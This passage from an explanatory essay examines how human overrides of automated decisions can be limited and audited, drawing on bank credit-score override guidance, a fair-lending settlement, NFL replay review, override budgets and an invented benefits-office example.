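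Lawmakers have understandably worried less about wrongful overrides. These laws are meant to protect people from machines, and a wrongful override often benefits the person concerned, as when a bank officer approves a loan that the applicant won't repay. But people also override machines to someone's disadvantage. The bail judges did so, usually wrongly, when they detained defendants against the algorithm's advice. If a manager rejects a European job applicant despite a green rating, Article 22 doesn't help the applicant, who would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination, because a human made the decision.

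## How can an override be limited so that it corrects more than it damages?

Laws on automated decisions do little to stop a reviewer from reversing correct outputs. Banks have dealt with this problem for decades, because loan officers can often overrule a credit score and bad loans cost money. American bank regulators publish detailed instructions for checking how well loan officers use these overrides.

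### Overriding a credit score

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. The bank chooses a cut-off that balances the loans it wants to make against the losses it can bear, and normally lends to everyone at or above it. A loan officer makes a high-side override when she turns down someone above the cut-off, and a low-side override when she lends to someone below it.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many US banks, describes three common types of override in its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose lending chapters date from 2007. In an informational override, the bank knows something that the score leaves out, such as that the applicant has just lost her job. A policy override follows a special rule for a certain kind of application. An intuitional override relies on someone's judgement rather than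 the model. Informational overrides are the easiest to defend, though most bail judges also had extra facts and used them badly.

Examiners look separately at the rates of high-side overrides, which refuse applicants who score above the cut-off, and low-side overrides, which approve applicants who score below it. Suppose 8,000 applicants score above a bank's cut-off and 2,000 score below it. If the bank refuses 160 of the first group and lends to 200 of the second, its overall override rate is only 3.6%, but its low-side rate is 10%. The FDIC (2024) warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off, though it accepts a temporary rise while staff get used to a new system. It also treats an almost complete lack of exceptions as a warning sign, because the lending policy may be too vague for anyone to break.

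The bank can then see how the 200 low-side loans turn out. The FDIC expects it to compare exception loans with loans made within the guidelines. Those ordinary loans include many to people with excellent scores, so the comparison can make the officers' choices look worse than they were. Suppose 8% of the exceptions default, compared with 3% of ordinary loans. If borrowers just above the cut-off default 7% of the time, the exceptions were only slightly worse than loans the bank was willing to make.

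Nobody can do the same for the 160 people above the cut-off whom the bank refused, because they never got a loan to repay. To find out whether such applicants would repay, a bank could lend to a small random share of the people its officers proposed to refuse. That would be cheaper than lending at random to people who scored below the cut-off, because the model predicts that most of these applicants would repay.

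### Why unexplained overrides raise fair-lending concerns

Deposit Guaranty National Bank in Mississippi let individual loan officers override the scores of home improvement loan applicants. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint*, officers did so often between 1995 and 1998, applied their criteria inconsistently and documented them poorly. The bank refused 8.9% of white applicants and 32.0% of African-American applicants. Those figures include some applications that the bank didn't score. Among scored applications, the government alleged that African-American applicants were at least three times as likely to be rejected as similar white applicants.

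The bank denied discriminating and settled without a trial. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, it put $3 million into a fund for rejected applicants. Its new owner had already moved the decisions from the branches to a central office, where senior staff reviewed every refusal. The owner also capped the percentage of overrides and let only a few senior managers make policy-level ones. The settlement barred the bank from giving branch loan officers that discretion again while the agreement lasted.

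An unexplained override is a problem even if the officer meant no harm, because nobody can check whether she would have done the same for someone else. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, tells examiners in its *Fair Lending* handbook how to test whether overrides are consistent. For example, they take the reason an officer gave for lending to a white applicant who scored below the cut-off and look for minority applicants with equal or better scores to whom the same reason applied. If the bank refused them, it has to explain why.

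That test requires a specific reason on file. The OCC lists frequent use of "other" or "miscellaneous" as a reason among its warning signs and tells examiners to be sceptical of a "gut feeling" unless the officer can point to a fact about creditworthiness. It doesn't accept "close call" as an explanation when applicants with the same characteristics got different results.

### American football reviews a judgement call

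Banks limit the grounds for an override, while sports leagues usually limit which decisions are open to review. In 2019 the National Football League loosened that limit for one season, with poor results.

Pass interference means illegally hindering an opponent who is trying to catch a pass. Late in a play-off game in January 2019, with the score tied, a Los Angeles Rams defender knocked down a New Orleans Saints receiver before the ball arrived. The officials missed the foul, and the Saints lost in overtime. Two months later, NFL team owners voted 31–1 to allow reviews of pass interference, including fouls that officials hadn't called, according to *Owners make pass interference non-calls reviewable*.

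Under the NFL's replay rule for the 2019 season, coaches could challenge a decision until the last two minutes of each half, when a replay official took over. A reversal required "clear and obvious visual evidence" that the ruling was wrong (NFL, *Competition Committee finalizes replay rule for 2019 season*).

| Decision on the field, 2019 regular season | Reviews | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
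| No interference | 74 | 21 | 28% |
| Interference | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| All | 101 | 24 | 24% |

These figures come from ProFootballTalk's *Did the expansion of replay to include pass interference work?* (2020), which also reported that coaches lost all 13 challenges to defensive interference flags. Sports Illustrated's *Why the NFL Scrapped Pass Interference Replay Review for 2020* (2020) counted 13 successes in 81 challenges. If both counts cover the same games, officials reversed the ruling in 11 of the 20 reviews that coaches hadn't requested.

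A low reversal rate doesn't prove that the rule failed, because a strict threshold is supposed to protect the original call. The problem was that viewers could see what looked like a foul on the replay and then watch the league let the original call stand. Mike Pereira, a former head of NFL officiating, objected that the league was calling the foul one way on the field and another way in replay. Two of the missed fouls he listed hurt the Saints, the club whose grievance had led to the rule. One happened in a game the Saints weren't playing in but, by his account, cost them a bye through the first round of the play-offs. The other came on the touchdown that knocked them out.

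With a lower threshold, officials would have corrected more of these calls, but they would also have replaced reasonable decisions with their own opinions more often. The Saints' coach suggested having three people review each call instead of relying on the league's head of officiating, according to Bleacher Report. Three reviewers would probably have been more consistent, but they would still have needed to agree on how much contact was too much.

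Nobody proposed renewing the rule. Rich McKay, who chaired the league's competition committee, said it had always feared "putting a totally subjective play into replay". The league prefers to review facts such as whether a foot touched the sideline. It might have kept a narrower review, such as one of whether a defender hit the receiver before the ball arrived. That would have covered the foul that prompted the experiment, though officials would still have had to judge whether the contact mattered.

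### A fixed budget of overrides

An organisation can also limit how many overrides a person makes. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel and colleagues work out how a caseworker should ration *K* overrides over *T* periods. In each period, two households want one place in a housing programme. The default rule gives it to the worse-off household, but the caseworker can use an override to give it to the other.

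Let Δ be the extra benefit from overriding now. It is zero whenever the worse-off household would benefit at least as much, which happens half the time in the model. Let *V*(*t*, *k*) be the total benefit she can expect with *t* periods and *k* overrides left. She should override if:

Δ ≥ *V*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1)

The right-hand side is the value of keeping the override for later. Suppose she has one override to use in two periods, and a useful override gains ten weeks of stable housing on average. If she waits, there is a one-in-two chance that an override will be useful in the second period, so waiting gains five weeks on average. She should override in the first period only if doing so would gain at least five weeks.

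The main result is that the size of the gains doesn't affect how often she should override, because if every gain doubled, the value of waiting would double too. How often she should override depends on how the gains are distributed. She should save her overrides if a few cases bring enormous gains, perhaps by getting someone away from immediate danger, but has less reason to wait if most gains are similar. In one set of two-period simulations, the best policy used the override in the first period 32% of the time when gains were fairly even, but only 20% when they were very uneven.

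Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with St. Louis homeless-service records from 2008 to 2014. They trained a simple decision tree on 34 facts about each household and counted a placement as an override when it differed from the tree's prediction. After a week in which 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) left transitional housing, the odds of a caseworker moving a household from transitional housing to a shelter were 19% lower. The odds of a move the other way were 10% higher, but that estimate is less certain. Caseworkers seem to have been less protective of scarce places when more were free, as the model predicts, but many other explanations of how people handle scarcity predict the same thing.

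The study doesn't show that a budget improves decisions. The researchers didn't observe a fixed budget in St. Louis. The caseworker in their model never makes a wrongful override, so limiting her overrides can't improve her results and may worsen them.

The case for a cap depends on reviewers' mistakes, which the model leaves out. Suppose a reviewer's 20 surest overrides each month are right 80% of the time, the next 20 are right 60% of the time, and the next 20 only 40%. With a cap of 40, she corrects 28 errors and introduces 12, a net gain of 16 correct decisions. Without it, she corrects 36 and introduces 24, a net gain of 12. But a cap helps only if she can tell which of her overrides are most likely to be right. The students who adjusted maths predictions in Zurich couldn't pick out the worst ones, so a cap would have reduced their good and bad changes about equally.

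An override budget also creates problems. Baseball teams keep a challenge if it succeeds because the machine shows at once whether they were right, but a caseworker may not find out for a year. She could use up her overrides for the month and then find an obvious error. Corrections that a document can prove should therefore not count towards the budget.

People can also get around a cap. A loan officer who helps one applicant fill in missing income, but not another, can change the score without recording an override. The OCC tells examiners to compare 50 rejected minority applicants just below the cut-off with 50 approved applicants from the comparison group just above it, to see whether staff helped both groups equally. Dan Immergluck, writing in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), warned that lenders could leave discriminatory overrides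 to outside brokers and report hardly any themselves.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Some banks use a band of scores instead of a single cut-off. The system decides the clear cases, and a person reviews applicants within the band. This helps because overrides do less damage where the system is often wrong.

The reviewer who catches 60% of errors but spoils 4% of correct outputs raised errors from 200 to 472 when she checked all 10,000 outputs of a machine with a 2% error rate. Suppose she instead checks only 1,000 cases that the machine identifies as uncertain, which contain 120 of its 200 errors. She corrects 72 of those errors and spoils about 35 of the 880 correct outputs, so total errors fall to 163. Her accuracy is the same, but 12% of the outputs she checks are now wrong, well above her break-even rate of 6.25%.

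She never sees the 80 errors outside the band. Some may be the worst ones, because a system can be wrong even when it shows no uncertainty, as when Robodebt calculated exact debts from a false assumption. The band may also be in the wrong place. The FDIC gives the example of a chart that predicts one bad account in 20 at a certain score when the bank actually gets five in 20. A band based on that chart would let many risky loans through without review.

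Uncertain cases can also be hard for people. At the 2026 World Cup, officials had to check the closest offsides themselves, though nobody can judge those by eye. An office should refer a case to a reviewer only if the reviewer has something to add, such as a document the system can't read or time to phone the applicant.

### Judging before seeing the output

An office can hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own, so that it doesn't anchor her judgement. She then has to look at the case, and the office learns how often she would have been right without the machine. Football's video assistant referee (VAR) protocol similarly requires the referee to make a decision before any review.

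Having a reviewer decide each case separately from the machine takes longer, and the office still needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose the machine is wrong in 2% of yes-or-no decisions and the reviewer in 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 10,000 cases, they will disagree in 1,160, and the machine will be right in 980 of those, or 84%. In another 20 cases both will be wrong, and the office won't notice because their answers match. If the reviewer's answer always prevailed, the office's error rate would rise from 2% to 10%. It is better to treat a disagreement as a reason to look for more evidence.

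A reviewer who must answer before seeing the machine's recommendation may defend her first answer when she should give way. She may also save time by entering whatever she expects the machine to recommend. The office could reduce both problems by hiding the recommendation in only a random tenth of cases and using those cases to check how well she judges without help.

### Written reasons and second reviewers

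Asking reviewers for a written reason when they override a decision discourages careless overrides and gives an auditor something to test. It also makes overriding more work than approving, so a tired reviewer may let an error through. An office can reduce this imbalance by also asking for a short reason for some randomly chosen approvals.

The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on whether an override needs one of them or both. If either person can reject an output, as with biometric matches under the EU AI Act, the pair catches more errors than a single reviewer but also spoils more correct outputs. If both must agree, they catch fewer errors and spoil fewer correct outputs. Suppose the reviewer from before, who catches 60% of errors and spoils 4% of correct outputs, is joined by an equally good colleague who judges independently. If both had to agree, they would catch 0.6² = 36%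 of errors and spoil 0.04² = 0.16% of correct outputs. The table applies this to the machine with a 2% error rate.

| Arrangement | Cases the first reviewer reads | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| One reviewer, every case | 10,000 | 120 | 392 | 472 |
| One reviewer, uncertain cases | 1,000 | 72 | 35 | 163 |
| Two must agree, every case | 10,000 | 72 | 16 | 144 |
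| Two must agree, uncertain cases | 1,000 | 43 | 1 | 158 |

Requiring two reviewers to agree on every case leaves the fewest errors, but reviewing only the uncertain cases gets most of the benefit with a tenth of the reading. The figures overstate how well pairs of reviewers perform, because a second reviewer who reads the first one's reasons will often make the same mistake.

Banks often use a second reviewer only for refusals. Fifth Third Bank said in the Federal Reserve's series that a committee met weekly to re-examine every mortgage refusal to a minority applicant. That can catch unfair refusals, but it can't show whether officers were too generous to other applicants. According to the introduction to the series, a subjective second review can itself produce unlawful differences if the bank has no consistent guidelines for it. The OCC allows such reviews if they compare refused applicants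 with similar approved applicants and don't apply a different standard to one group.

### Auditing the overrides

An audit starts with a record of what the machine recommended, what the reviewer changed, why, and what information the reviewer had at the time. If the office stores only the final decision, it can't later tell a correction from a wrongful override. Banks often keep a code on an exception loan after the original reason for the exception no longer applies, and the FDIC tells examiners to check whether removing codes would distort the results.

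An auditor should re-check a random sample of the decisions that nobody changed or appealed. If the auditor checks 300 of them and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean about 1,000 errors a year in an office that makes 100,000 decisions a year.

The office can then look at outcomes such as loan defaults, where they exist, but it has to allow for the effect of overrides on the data. The FDIC warns that overrides can seriously compromise attempts to check the model, because the people who got loans are no longer the ones the score would have chosen.

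Comparing reviewers is fair only if they get similar cases, so the office should assign cases at random where it can. The OCC accepts that one underwriter may be stricter than another, but asks the bank to show that the stricter one was strict with everybody. Small samples can mislead. If an auditor checks 20 of a caseworker's overrides and finds that 12 were right, her true success rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. That is too little evidence to take away her power to override, but enough to justify checking more of her cases.

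### An invented benefits office

Suppose a county office receives 10,000 applications a month for help with rent. Software compares each applicant's income with a limit of $2,000 a month, checks that they attended an interview, and recommends approval or refusal. It decides the 9,000 clear cases and sends the other 1,000 to caseworkers.

One applicant, Dana, usually earns $1,700 a month, but her employer has just paid her $600 that it owed from last year. The software reads her income as $2,300 and marks the case as uncertain because that figure is much higher than in earlier months. A caseworker reads the file before seeing the recommendation, finds the payslip and records Dana as eligible. She then sees that the software recommends refusal. The caseworker can correct the income herself because a document proves the right figure, and the correction doesn't count towards her monthly limit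 on overrides.

Dana also missed her interview, and says she was in hospital. Whether that excuses her is a judgement call. The caseworker selects illness from the office's list of accepted reasons, attaches the discharge letter and uses one of her overrides. To refuse someone the software had approved, the caseworker would have needed a colleague to agree. The office is stricter about those overrides because it thinks losing rent money does more harm than a month's overpayment.

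At the end of the month, an auditor checks 300 of the 9,000 automatic decisions and finds three wrongful refusals. That suggests about 90 in total, although the true number could plausibly be from 20 to 260. All three applicants had received back pay, like Dana, but in amounts too small to look unusual. More overrides wouldn't help people whose cases never reach a caseworker, so the office corrects the software's rule and re-runs every refusal the rule affected, including those that nobody appealed.

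One morning the link to the payroll records fails. The office has set the software to stop and show "no result" when this happens, rather than carry on with last month's figures. Wimbledon's umpire in 2025 had no such warning when the ball tracking was switched off. People who already receive help continue to get it. New applications are a bigger problem, because the software normally decides 450 a day and the caseworkers only 50. The caseworkers therefore start with the people closest to eviction, using a paper checklist and making provisional awards. Everyone else gets a message with a date by which to expect a decision. The caseworkers know the checklist because they each decide a few cases a month without the software.

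When the link returns, the office compares the decisions caseworkers made by hand with what the software recommends. Someone reviews each disagreement before any decision is reversed. Because the caseworkers couldn't have seen the recommendations, these cases also give the auditor an unusually good test of how well caseworkers decide on their own.
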